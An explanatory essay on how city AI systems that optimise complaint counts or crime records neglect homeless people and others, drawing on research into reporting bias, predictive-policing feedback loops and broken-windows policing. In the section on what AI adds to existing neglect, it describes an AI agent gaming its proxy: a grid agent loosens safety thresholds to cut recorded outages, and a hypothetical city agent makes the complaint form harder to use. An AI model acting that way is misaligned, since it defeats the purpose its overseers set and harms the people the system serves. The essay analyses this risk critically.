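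They define the externality as ΔB, the social utility of the system the provider actually chooses minus that of the system it would have chosen had it known B exactly. A negative ΔB is the harm caused by the provider's error about B. For one class of smooth utility functions, they find that ΔB grows roughly with the square of the error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the harm. By this reckoning, a city does little damage by slightly underestimating the harm of a removal, but may do a great deal by counting it as zero.

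Their main example is Waze, an app that finds drivers the fastest route. When the motorway near Leonia, New Jersey, was busy, the app sent drivers through the town, which filled with traffic at rush hour. The app's users were the drivers, not the people of Leonia. The town briefly closed its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. A shorter companion paper, *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018), notes that Waze had no explicit way to hear from people who were affected by its routes but did not use it. Some residents elsewhere reported false road closures to keep the cars away.

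A city's complaint app is a little better in this respect, since a person living in a tent can file a report if they have a phone. But the app is designed for reporting problems with a place, and it is unlikely to have an option for reporting that a crew took someone's tent.

Making a system fair among the people it counts would not fix this. Kulynych and colleagues imagine a policing system that sends out patrols with the same rate of false alarms in every district. Such a system could still send officers to minority neighbourhoods far too often. They add that even a provider with perfect knowledge of B may have no good option. If the city has no rooms to offer, an outreach visit will house nobody, however the software is set.

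### Forgotten, or left out on purpose

So far we have assumed that the city meant well and made a mistake. Overdorf and colleagues object to treating every such case as an accident, because the choices behind a harmful objective "may in fact be intentional". A provider may have no reason to put society's welfare ahead of its own benefit.

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, distinguish careless from deliberate omission using the example of a shirt company looking for the cheapest cloth. Its calculation leads it to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The omission was careless if the analyst did not know about the conditions, and deliberate if the analyst did. The calculation is the same in both cases, so an outsider cannot tell from reading it whether the omission was deliberate.

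The formula 10x + 12y likewise does not show whether an analyst forgot the eight people whom each sweep moves on or was told to leave them out. An auditor would have to look at earlier drafts, minutes and emails, and find out whether anyone had told the analyst what happens to people after a sweep. An official who forgot these people may welcome a corrected formula, but if the official left them out on purpose, correcting it will probably take a council vote or a court order.

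An interest often loses out because no one representing it helped choose the objective. Laufer and colleagues describe a company board deciding how to use its earnings. The board may choose to pay dividends if it has no union representative, but might spend more on wages if it has one. Either decision can be "optimal" for the objective the board agreed on. They warn against treating that word as a justification, since almost any decision is optimal for some objective. The 20-sweep plan is optimal for one objective, but doing nothing would be optimal if the aim were to minimise removals.

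Recent work has widened the list of people whose interests may be omitted. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) separate internal stakeholders, who take part in the optimisation, from external ones, who are much the same as affected non-users. They trace unintended harm to ignorance, error and the pursuit of short-term goals. They also note that an organisation's objective can leave out people inside it. The complaint count does not measure how a city sanitation worker feels about having to throw a stranger's blankets into a truck.

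Even a complete objective would not guarantee a good result. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), bad results can come from a wrong objective or from the AI system and the person in charge having different information. For example, a city might rightly decide to count removals but rely on crews to report them, so it would not know about any the crews left out.

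### When an omitted interest survives

The claim that neglected interests get worse has real exceptions, and a buyer should check for them before assuming the worst.

Sometimes the omitted interest improves along with the proxy. Wang and Huang accept that a quality outside the evaluation can "free-ride" on effort that goes into a related one. For example, a crew that empties bins at a camp ends complaints about rubbish and also makes the camp healthier for the people in it. Whether the omitted interest gets worse can also depend on the period over which the city counts. Suppose a sweep ends 10 complaints, but 8 return within a month because people pitch their tents round the corner, while complaints ended by an outreach visit stay closed. Over the month, a sweep ends only 2 complaints in 5 hours, or 0.4 an hour, compared with 0.6 for a visit, so the best plan becomes five visits. They end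 60 complaints, house 15 people and move nobody, although the city still counts only complaints. Visits end more complaints per hour than sweeps when more than 7 in 10 of the complaints ended by a sweep return.

When an omitted interest is protected only by luck, a new option can end that protection. Humane World for Animals reports that complaints about dogs fell in two Indian cities as more dogs were sterilised, so a complaint count there favoured sterilisation, which left the dogs on their streets. If the law also let the cities remove dogs permanently, the same count might favour removal.

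An omitted interest may also escape harm because protecting it uses no shared resources. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute uses resources, which is why the robot gains by cutting the unnamed ones. But starting sweeps at ten in the morning instead of six might take no extra crew time, and it would let people sleep. Neither time would then serve the system's objective better, so people's sleep would depend on the start time somebody entered when setting up the software.

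Spare capacity has a similar effect. If the city in the example had only 50 open complaints, five sweeps would end them all in 25 hours, with 40 removals. One sweep and four visits would also end them all, in 85 hours, with 8 removals and 12 people housed. Because both plans end every complaint, the city could choose the kinder one without doing worse on its objective. But if the software breaks ties by choosing the plan that takes the fewest hours, the crew will make five sweeps.

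Staff discretion is the most important exception in practice. Staff may put effort into things they aren't rewarded for, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, so a crew leader can leave a sick woman's tent until Thursday. People also fill gaps in their instructions. A crew hired to clear a car park knows it mustn't crush a wheelchair, even if the contract doesn't mention wheelchairs. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out that contracts between humans are usually incomplete too, and that outside structures support them. They want AI systems to reproduce the way people draw on those structures, and they include "others affected by the agent's behavior" among the people whose values count.

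Discretion is unreliable protection because staff use it for people they sympathise with, as the Newark officer did for the street's regulars but not for strangers.

### What AI adds to neglect that officials already practise

Officials neglected people long before they had software, as the history of vagrancy laws shows, and a clerk could work out the 20-sweep plan by hand. So the case against AI here has to be that it makes existing neglect worse.

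The best argument that AI makes an omitted interest worse off is that it makes a city better at pursuing its stated goal. Suppose the crew used to make 12 sweeps and 2 visits, out of habit or because one supervisor believed in outreach. New software recommends 20 sweeps, and the city complies. It ends 56 more complaints, moves people on 64 more times and houses 6 fewer. The goal has not changed, but the supervisor's preference no longer affects how the city pursues it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more generally that a flawed proxy is dangerous when the agent pursuing it is competent. In their model, an agent that acts at random does little harm, but a sufficiently capable one that pursues a fixed proxy causes a catastrophe. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that if the agent's capabilities are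 limited enough, even a crude proxy can leave people better off than before.

The theorem concerns AI far more capable than a program that ranks camps, and it relies on strong assumptions about how little one outcome reveals about the value of another. But one of the paper's examples is close to city work. An AI agent that runs an electricity grid's software aims to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Similarly, a city agent with access to the complaint form could lower the complaint count by making the form harder to complete. The invented crew can only sweep or visit, but a more capable system could find actions that nobody listed.

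Speed matters because people have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, letting the human revise the proxy is guaranteed to improve the outcome only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A Dallas truck is due back at each house about every 30 days. If the council reviewed the objective once a year, an error could persist for about twelve rounds before the review.

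When a city learned about camps from complaints and patrols, people who kept out of sight were often left alone. Cameras on every refuse truck will find many of them, removing this unintended protection. Whether being found helps them depends, as in San Jose, on whom the city sends.

Giving an AI agent more tools makes it harder to check. Wang and Huang count at least one thing to check for each tool, and one more for each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, an agent with 4 tools has at least 10 things to check, and an agent with 10 tools has at least 55. A city that let one agent read reports, schedule crews, write to owners and call a towing company would have to test combinations of these tools as well as each tool on its own. Wang and Huang leave experimental tests of their predictions to future work.

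An omitted interest may not get worse, for several reasons. Crews and officers are still scarce. If the city has 100 hours of their time, finding more camps does not produce more sweeps, and in Dallas the cameras have flagged far more properties than inspectors have cited. Software can apply a humane rule consistently at any hour, and it can be built without the local officer's suspicion of strangers. A scheduling program has no sympathy, but an agent based on a language model may have learned some consideration for people in training, which in Wang and Huang's terms means a λ below 1. A council can also read and amend a written objective, which it cannot do with a supervisor's habits.

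A city could find out which effect is larger by introducing the software in some districts before others and comparing removals per crew-hour, the share of hours spent on outreach and how often crew leaders depart from the plan. If these stayed the same, the software would have added nothing to the existing neglect. If removals fell because the software showed that an extra bin or a toilet ended more complaints than a sweep, the worry would be wrong for that city. The comparison needs a record of how crews spent their hours before the software arrived, so the city has to start keeping one before it signs the contract.

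## Trace the data to the people who supply it

Most cities already hold years of complaints that residents made by phone or app, and reports that officers wrote about people they stopped, fined or arrested. Residents complain when they notice something, mind it and think the city might respond, and officers record arrests only where they are present. These records therefore depend on what callers dislike and where officers patrol, as well as on the state of the streets. If a city feeds them to new software, the software will treat them as showing where the city's problems are.

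### What a complaint count mixes together

Suppose that in one month people dump 100 mattresses in Northside and 200 in Southside. Northside residents report 60% of theirs and Southside residents 20%, so the city receives 60 reports from Northside and 40 from Southside. A crew that divides its time by reports will spend 60% of it in Northside, which has only a third of the mattresses. Nobody can spot the mistake from the report totals, because they would be the same if Northside had 300 mattresses and residents reported 20% of them, while Southside had 50 and residents reported 80%.

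A fairness measure can fail to reveal the mistake too. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), on the use of AI to sort New York's complaints, includes an equity measure that divides the number of complaints the city escalates by the number it receives. If the city escalates half the complaints from each neighbourhood, the measure shows no disparity, even though the city has dealt with 30 of Northside's 100 mattresses and 20 of Southside's 200. The paper acknowledges that gaps in reporting carry over into the measure unless somebody corrects them first.

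People who face the same problem don't all report it. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, point out that someone used to rats may be less likely to complain than someone who sees one in the flat for the first time. Others don't report problems because they don't trust the government or doubt that it will respond.

### Separating problems from reports

An auditor can sometimes separate the two by using duplicate reports, which many analysts throw away. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022), the first report of a fallen tree establishes that it exists, and the reports that follow measure how readily people in that place report. If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate λ per day, the expected wait between the tree falling and the first report is 1/λ days. Nobody observes that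 wait, but λ can be estimated as

λ = duplicate reports ÷ total days of observation after the first report

Observation stops when the city inspects the tree, or after a fixed period. Suppose an auditor follows 50 mattresses in each neighbourhood for ten days after the first report, which gives 500 days of observation in each. If 250 duplicate reports arrive in Northside, the reporting rate λ is 0.5 per day and the average delay is two days. If 50 arrive in Southside, λ is 0.1 per day and the average delay is ten days.

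Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition waited 2.2 days for its first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. People in denser, richer and whiter areas, and in areas with more graduates, reported problems faster. People in the Bronx reported the most dangerous trees quickly, but the city still took a long time to deal with them.

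The method requires a city that logs duplicate reports, and it suits problems that unconnected passers-by can see. It is harder to use for bedbugs in a flat, because the people who might report them probably talk to each other.

Kontokosta and Hong had a better benchmark for complaints because Kansas City, Missouri, had inspected 29,884 stretches of street and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers used the scores, the length of the streets and the number of properties to calculate how many complaints to expect from each neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods that complained more than expected had an average street score of 68 and a median income of about $77,000, compared with below 50 and about $36,000 for those that complained less than expected. They then compared three ways of sharing out pothole repairs.

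| Basis for sharing out repairs | Poorest quarter of neighbourhoods | Richest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 413 | 401 |
| Street scores | 543 | 319 |
| Complaints adjusted for reporting habits | 626 | 320 |

The adjusted figures assume that expected complaints fall in direct proportion as the street score rises, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact numbers.

The newer *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of problem. It combined 9.6 million New York reports of 139 types with about a million inspections, which covered only five types. An inspection that follows a report has the same bias as the report, so the study kept only inspections made for other reasons. Where conditions were equal, richer, whiter, denser and better-educated neighbourhoods again reported more. Predictions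 that used both sources matched the inspectors' ratings far better than predictions from reports alone.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The Living Library mentions earlier studies of Boston and San Francisco in which 311 systems did not disadvantage poorer residents or ethnic minorities. In Kansas City, poorer neighbourhoods under-reported bad streets, but more of their complaints were about dangerous or neglected property. New York neighbourhoods with older residents reported tree problems a little more slowly in Liu and colleagues' data, but reported more overall in Balachandar and colleagues' data. So a correction that works for one service could be wrong for another.

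All these corrections treat a missing report as a sign of unmet need, which is reasonable for a pothole because nobody wants one. But a resident who walks past a tent without calling may not mind it, or may mind it less than seeing the police arrive. If an analyst adjusts for the missing reports, the system will send crews to the streets whose residents are most tolerant.

### Who called the police in San Francisco

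*Complaint-Oriented Policing* (Herring, 2019) combines 3.9 million San Francisco call records with fieldwork from 2014 to 2017, during which Herring rode with police officers and lived for nine months on the streets, in shelters and in cheap hotels. Between 2013 and 2017, the number of people sleeping outside grew by less than 1%, while police dispatches for homeless complaints rose by 72% and complaints to 311 rose by 781%. The city's reporting app had added a category for "homeless concerns" in 2015, and new flats and offices were going up on land where homeless people had long camped out of sight. Software that used these calls to forecast homelessness would have wrongly predicted a surge.

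A police lieutenant told Herring that complaints led to more than 90% of encounters between police and homeless people. The complaints came from residents, businesses, other city departments and politicians. One officer had to leave his list of calls to clear a plaza near an elected official's home. Business improvement districts, where firms pay an extra tax for cleaning and security, covered 5% of the city's land but accounted for 28% to 32% of the dispatches. Over eight years, callers at 80 addresses complained about once a week. One morning, two officers drove past eleven tents to reach one opposite a gym that often complained, although all twelve tents broke the same rule.

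In 89% of dispatches, the officers told people to move along without citing or arresting them. Herring and two colleagues asked 351 homeless people where they had gone after their most recent order. Only 9% had gone indoors, often to a library or a bus. Most of the others had moved a few blocks, where someone else could complain about them. An officer told Herring that by moving someone he was "just creating another call". After the city cleared its largest tent camp, monthly complaints rose from just under 4,000 to more than 5,000.

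The callers often had good reasons to complain. Officers sympathised with parents whose children saw people injecting drugs in the street. Some callers wanted help for the person they reported. One described a woman as very sick, with blood on her body, but the woman got a citation instead of an ambulance. The volume of complaints also hurt people with no connection to the camps. While officers were offering homeless people bus tickets out of town, one officer pointed out a domestic abuse call that had waited for more than an hour.

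A city's police records can change even when people's behaviour doesn't. *Complaint-Oriented "Services"* (Herring, 2021) reports that police action against homeless people in San Francisco neighbourhoods increased immediately after new shelters opened. Software trained on citations could misclassify such an increase as a rise in rule-breaking near the shelters.

### When officers create the data that direct them

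Enforcement records can also create a feedback loop. Officers find offences where the software sends them, those offences enter the data, and the software sends officers back to the same places. The two best-known demonstrations are no longer current, but they show the mechanism well.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but two areas, both largely poor and non-white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. Lum and Isaac then ran the arrest records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a program that forecast crime from the type, place and time of past crimes. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. In a further simulation, they added 20% to the crimes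 observed wherever the algorithm sent officers, and its forecasts became increasingly concentrated on those places.

This was a simulation, and Oakland's police did not use the algorithm this way. PredPol told Mic, for *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not forecast drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. With this reply, PredPol answered the charge against its product but also conceded that some police records are unfit for forecasting crime.

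In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled predictive policing as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two areas, A and B. Each day a ball is drawn, and an officer visits the area that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. To match the crime rates, B should get 52% of the visits. But B gains balls slightly faster, so the officer visits it more often and adds still more of its balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of visits eventually approaches 100%. If the two crime rates are equal, the split settles at a random level that depends on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start.

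Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight and both match the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives A 46.4% of the visits, close to the correct 47.6%. With crime rates of 10% in A and 30% in the other area, A gets 17.7% when it should get 25%. But these calculations assume that residents of both areas report crime equally readily. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which forecasts based on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes.

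Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how much time officers spend in each area. They keep all crimes reported by residents. If two areas have equal crime, and officers spend 90% of their days in area A and 10% in area B, they will discover 90 crimes in A for every 10 in B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine in each. To do this, a city needs to log where its officers went and mark whether each record came from an officer or a resident.

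### Evidence from PredPol in use

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large US jurisdiction where PredPol marked squares 500 feet wide for patrol on each shift. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the forecast, which changed the squares shown to officers. The program kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares shown to officers with similar ones that were not. Serious property and violent crime fell by about 30% in the squares shown to officers, with no sign that it had moved nearby. Racial disparities also grew in traffic incidents and in arrests for serious violent crime, the latter because arrests of white people fell.

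Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the offence. When patrols deter burglary, the area produces fewer burglary records, and the software becomes less likely to send officers back. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise with more patrols, because officers find these offences by looking for them. Officers find public drinking, camping and litter the same way, so a system for keeping order is more prone to the runaway loop than one that forecasts burglary.

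PredPol's founders reported from a trial in Los Angeles that the racial pattern of arrests was much the same whether the software or a human analyst chose the places to patrol. Semsar and colleagues object that the trial did not examine how long-term use of the software changes where patrols go. They simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback both with PredPol's method and with ordinary hot-spot policing, where officers go to places with many past crimes. PredPol's method was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster than that of hot-spot policing, and in some runs it sent the larger share of officers to white neighbourhoods. A city therefore can't assume that giving up the software will end the feedback loop, or that it already knows which residents will be harmed.

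The Markup (2021) analysed real PredPol forecasts and, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), found that they were often many times more numerous in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. PredPol replies that its algorithm uses no data on race, but in a segregated city an address can reveal much the same information.

Cities have also rejected police technology for reasons unrelated to feedback. Hindmon and Rusch (2026) report in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* that the council voted in November 2026 to remove licence-plate readers and smart streetlights amid worries about privacy and police abuse. That decision concerned surveillance, and patrols can create a feedback loop without either device.

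### People and animals who are only the subject of a report

San Francisco gave Herring the date, address and outcome of each complaint about homeless people that its police attended, but those records don't show where the person slept next or what they lost. They would list only an arrest as the outcome for Cindy, a woman in her sixties with diseased legs who packed up more slowly than her neighbours. Officers arrested her and waited nearly half an hour for a sanitation truck to take everything she owned. She was out of jail in three hours and wasn't charged, but she no longer had a tent.

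Homeless people can file reports too. But Herring found that being repeatedly ordered to move had made people distrust public agencies in general, so they have less reason to call than the residents who complain about them.

A dog enters the data only when a person objects to it or worries about it. Kansas City's 311 line takes reports about animal control, potholes and missed rubbish collections. A line like this gets no reports about a street dog that sleeps all day and bothers nobody, or about the woman in Delhi who hides its medicine in bread. Software trained on such reports would learn mostly about dogs that bite, bark or are injured. It would also miss some of the people they bite, such as a child in a district where few families call the city.

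Adjusting for under-reporting can't fill this gap, because it estimates how many more calls residents would have made about the man in the tent, not what he would have asked for.

### Would cameras solve the problem?

Supporters of camera surveys reply that a camera passes every house, whoever lives there. Data-Smart City Solutions compared a street scan by the company Cyvl with 14 years of 311 reports and found that the scan picked up damage whether or not the neighbours used 311. It calls this even coverage a potential check on unequal reporting. In the mattress example, if a scan found all 300, the crew would correctly spend two-thirds of its time in Southside.

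Residents' complaints can shape what a city's cameras look for. San Jose ran its camera pilot to handle 311 complaints more efficiently, according to Tomorrow's World Today (2024). Residents had reported illegal dumping 6,247 times and graffiti 5,666 times in the previous year, and homeless encampments 914 times in part of 2024. The software then searched for what they had reported.

Suppose Northside and Southside each have ten tents. Northside residents report all ten of theirs, while Southside residents, who know the people in the tents, report none. A crew that follows complaints will clear ten tents, and a crew that follows the cameras will clear twenty. Using the cameras makes coverage even, but it doubles the number of tents cleared because Northside's idea of a defect is now applied to Southside too.

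Data-Smart City Solutions warns against treating the scan as the "objective" answer, because it records a single moment, while residents' reports show what they cared about over years. A pothole will still be there when the camera car passes, but a threat, a dog bite or a night of shouting will be over. A city that replaced complaints with cameras would therefore stop hearing about some of the things that frighten people most.

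### Checks to run on a dataset

An auditor can run most of these checks with records the city already has.

- Find out whether each record came from a resident, a business, a city department or an officer. Then count each address no more than once a month and see whether the ranking of streets changes.
- Plot complaints against an independent count of the same thing, and mark the date of every new app or complaint category. In San Francisco this would have exposed the false surge.
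- Compare complaints with inspections that nobody requested. To find these for rats, Balachandar and colleagues looked for weeks in which inspectors had visited many buildings in the same small area.
- If the city logs duplicates, estimate reporting delays by neighbourhood, after removing repeat calls from the same person.
- Separate what officers discovered from what residents reported, discount the discoveries by patrol time, and run the system again. If the city has no patrol log, leave out offences that officers find mainly by looking for them.
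- Send a few crews or inspectors to streets chosen at random, and keep their findings apart from the rest. Neither callers nor the software will have influenced where they went.
- Check how any fairness measure defines equal treatment. A measure that divides by complaints will favour the neighbourhoods that complain most.
- For each category, ask a sample of residents who did not call why they didn't. They may have given up on the city, or they may have been content to leave things alone.
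- Look for any field that holds information from the person in the tent, or from someone who knows the dog. If there is none, the data can help a crew find them but cannot tell it what they need.

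## Check whether more order brings more safety

Cities often defend spending on tidy streets by saying that it prevents serious crime, which is the broken windows argument. If they are right, people who never complained about litter benefit too, and a designer should count that benefit in the system's favour. The size of the benefit depends a lot on what the police do.

The fullest evidence is a 2024 review by Braga and colleagues of programmes in which police tried to cut crime by dealing with disorder. They found 56 studies containing 59 tests, 51 of them in the United States. Each test compared recorded crime before and after the programme in places that had it and places that did not. In 12 tests, researchers assigned the places at random, which is the best protection against comparing a street that was already improving with one that was getting worse. The comparison places still had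 ordinary policing, so the results show what disorder policing adds to it.

In 39 of the tests, officers worked with residents and other agencies, an approach the review calls community problem-solving. In the other 20, they relied on aggressive order maintenance.

### How to read the effect

For each test, Braga and colleagues took four counts of crime:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Places with the programme | a | b |
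| Comparison places | c | d |

They combined the counts into a relative incident rate ratio:

RIRR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

A ratio above 1 means that crime fell further, or rose less, where the programme ran. They then averaged the natural logarithms of the ratios, giving precise tests more weight. For the 54 tests with usable counts, the average was 0.233, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.122 to 0.344.

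The paper reports 0.233 as a 26% reduction in crime, because e^0.233 is about 1.26. That conversion is wrong because b, the crimes left after the programme, is on the bottom of the ratio. Suppose both sets of places start with 100 crimes and the comparison places stay at 100. A ratio of 1.26 then means that 100 ÷ b = 1.26, so b is about 79 and crime has fallen by 21%, which is 1 − e^(−0.233). The 26% is how much more crime there would have been without the programme. The same correction shrinks the paper's other percentages but does not change which results are statistically significant.

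| Tests | Average log ratio | Reduction stated in the paper | Corrected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 0.233 | 26% | 21% |
| Community problem-solving (35) | 0.286 | 33% | 25% |
| Aggressive order maintenance (19) | 0.090 | No significant effect | 9%, not significant |
| Problem-solving at crime hot spots (22) | 0.368 | Almost 45% | 31% |
| Areas next to the programme (22) | 0.216 | 24% | 19% |

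A fifth less crime is still a large benefit. The reduction is 19% when the analysis includes only randomized tests, and 14% when it uses the least favourable result from every study. Crime also fell in the surrounding areas, and of the 30 tests that measured crime there, only 3 found that it had simply moved there. However, the tests did not record where people went after officers told them to leave.

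### How sure is the difference between the two methods?

Braga and colleagues advise police departments to avoid one-dimensional enforcement. The International Association of Chiefs of Police agrees, telling its members in *Fixing the Right Broken Windows* that problem-solving reduces crime more than arrest-driven tactics and preserves trust. But the evidence against aggressive policing is weaker than the table suggests. The interval around its average effect runs from −0.077 to 0.258, which means anything from an 8% rise in crime to a 23% fall, so the review does not establish whether aggressive policing works.

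The gap between the methods is uncertain too. The paper reports it as significant, but a simple comparison of the two published averages gives a difference of 0.196, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.42 that just includes zero. Some of the gap may also come from where the police worked. About 60% of the problem-solving studies concentrated on hot spots, compared with about 24% of the aggressive ones, and policing hot spots tends to work whatever the tactic. In larger areas, where the comparison is fairer, problem-solving cut crime by about 15%, while the aggressive method again had no significant effect.

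Individual studies of aggressive policing have had mixed results. Crime fell after police saturated part of Newark with patrols, and across 80 Colombian cities it also fell where police made more arrests. A randomized trial in three Californian towns found no significant change in crime or fear of crime.

A buyer could easily miss the difference between problem-solving and aggressive enforcement. The US Justice Department's website CrimeSolutions rates disorder policing as a whole "Effective", based on an earlier version of the review with 30 tests. According to the same page, problem-solving did much better than aggressive enforcement, but a salesman could quote the overall rating to sell software that sends officers out to write tickets.

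Some of the most useful examples for a designer involved little or no policing of people on the street. In San Diego, the city used its housing code to make property managers deal with disorder in problem apartment blocks, and crime there fell by 60% in a randomized experiment. In Philadelphia, researchers randomly assigned vacant lots to be planted with grass and trees and given a low fence, to be only mown and cleared of rubbish, or to be left as they were. Shootings fell by almost 7% around the planted lots and by 9% around those that were only mown and cleared. The police took no part, so this trial is not among the 59 tests. Cleveland already surveys its vacant lots with a camera car, and it could send the resulting list to a mowing crew.

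### Does disorder cause crime?

Researchers still dispute whether disorder leads to crime, though a programme based on that theory can work even if the theory is wrong. In *Disorder and Decline* (1990), Wesley Skogan used surveys of 40 neighbourhoods in several American cities and found that poverty and instability were linked to robbery through disorder, as the theory would suggest. Bernard Harcourt reanalysed the data in 1998, dropped several neighbourhoods where disorder and crime were most closely linked, and found no connection in the rest. Other scholars replied that dropping the neighbourhoods with the weakest links would have made the connection stronger. The objection is fair, but a result that depends on a handful of neighbourhoods is fragile, whichever ones are dropped.

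In Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush's Chicago study, most of the link between disorder and crime vanished after they adjusted for neighbourhood characteristics. Critics answered that disorder might cause crime by changing those characteristics, for example by making neighbours less willing to act together, in which case adjusting for them would hide a real effect. They also objected that the researchers had recorded street disorder in the morning, when less of it is visible. In two 2019 papers, Daniel O'Brien and colleagues reported little or no support for the theory. Ralph Taylor followed Baltimore neighbourhoods over time, which comes closer to testing the sequence in the original essay. He found modest support, though a neighbourhood's starting condition predicted later crime better than its disorder did.

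The dispute affects what a system should look for. If disorder itself invites crime, removing any of it should help, and a camera's count of graffiti and tents would be a fair proxy for danger. If crime depends on particular opportunities, such as an unlit stairwell or a landlord who ignores drug dealing, clearing every tent in the district could leave those opportunities in place. Braga and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Few evaluations have tested the steps between disorder and crime, and those that did found little evidence that tidying a place made residents less afraid or more willing to keep order themselves. Designers should therefore rank places by recorded harm where possible, rather than assume that the untidiest street is the most dangerous.

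### New York in the 1990s

New York made broken windows policing famous. Between 1993 and 2013, the rate of arrests for minor offences rose by more than half, and violent crime fell by about 72%, from 1,800 to 500 per 100,000 residents. But the city also introduced CompStat, a system for holding commanders to account for crime figures, and did more to combat illegal guns. The economy improved, and imprisonment and immigration rose. Some researchers who tried to isolate the effect of the arrests found a large effect, some found a small one, and others found none.

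Later evidence from New York has not settled the argument. In *Advocates say Mayor Mamdani's NYPD isn't curbing broken-windows policing* (Feuerherd, 2026), a spokesperson for the New York City Police Department (NYPD) says that misdemeanour arrests halved between 2010 and 2018. One analyst blames a long retreat from such arrests for the rise in serious crime after 2020. Yet the NYPD (2026) announced that the city had 322 shootings in the first half of 2026, the fewest on record for that period. The previous low, 337, was set in 2018, by which time misdemeanour arrests had halved, and was equalled in 2025. One city's history cannot show what would have happened under a different policy, so the 59 tests with comparison areas deserve more weight.

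### Costs outside the crime figures

Crime rates reflect prevented robberies but not police stops of people who have done nothing wrong. New York's officers recorded more than 4 million stops from 2004 to 2013, including 680,000 in 2011. Most led to no arrest and turned up nothing illegal, according to *Racial and ethnic disparities in “stop-and-frisk” experience among young sexual minority men*. In Floyd v. City of New York (2013), a federal court ruled that the stop-and-frisk programme violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and the guarantee of equal protection. By 2000, the most common arrest for a minor offence was for smoking marijuana in public view. Most of those arrested were Black or Hispanic, and Black and Hispanic arrestees were more likely than white arrestees to be convicted and sentenced.

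The police surges also affected children at school. *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth* (Legewie and Fagan, 2018) studied Operation Impact, which began in January 2004. The NYPD sent about 1,500 recent police academy graduates into high-crime "impact zones", told to enforce laws on minor offences strictly and stop people often. It added, moved or removed zones about every six months. In the city's public elementary and middle schools, 18.3% of Black pupils lived in an impact zone at some point, compared with 0.7% of white pupils.

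Because the zones started at different times, Legewie and Fagan could compare changes in test scores. Suppose that scores fall by 3 points in a neighbourhood when it becomes a zone, and by 1 point over the same period in a neighbourhood that becomes a zone later. The estimated effect is then a loss of 2 points. Applying this method, known as difference-in-differences, to more than 250,000 pupils aged 9 to 15, and allowing for earlier crime, they found that the surges substantially lowered the scores of Black boys aged 13 to 15. They found no clear effect on Black girls or Hispanic pupils. School attendance also fell, which suggests that some pupils were avoiding an institution they associated with the police. (School safety agents in New York belong to the police force.)

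Violent crime fell modestly in the zones, and less violence should help children learn, so the estimated loss is net of any such gain. The estimate also includes boys whom police never stopped, because the study grouped pupils by where they lived. It could still be wrong if something else changed in a neighbourhood just as the police arrived, and adjusting for earlier crime removes only part of that risk.

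Legewie and Fagan also describe a study of the same programme by John MacDonald and colleagues, which found that the extra officers helped to reduce crime but the stops contributed little. If so, the police could have kept most of the benefit without most of the stops. Andrew Bacher-Hicks and Elijah de la Campa similarly found no effect of police stops on felony crime, according to Chalkbeat's *Stop-and-frisk under Michael Bloomberg led more black students to drop out* (2020). The article also reports their finding, from a separate paper, that stops raised dropout among Black pupils.

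The evidence on mental health is weaker. In *Aggressive Policing and the Mental Health of Young Urban Men*, Geller and colleagues (2014) surveyed young men about their encounters with the police. Those who reported more stops, or more intrusive ones, also reported more symptoms of trauma and anxiety. The survey cannot show that the stops caused the symptoms, because dangerous streets could lead to both, and an anxious man may remember a stop more vividly. But a city that measures its policing only by crime would have no reason to check whether stops harm mental health.

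### New York's quality-of-life teams

In April 2025 New York created a Quality of Life Division, whose local Q-Teams deal with noise, illegal parking, encampments and similar complaints. *Mayor Adams, NYPD Commissioner Tisch Launch new Quality of Life Division* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2025) describes Q-Stat, a tracker modelled on CompStat that analyses 311 requests. Officials were to meet monthly to look for trouble spots and consider solutions other than enforcement. The teams expanded citywide that summer.

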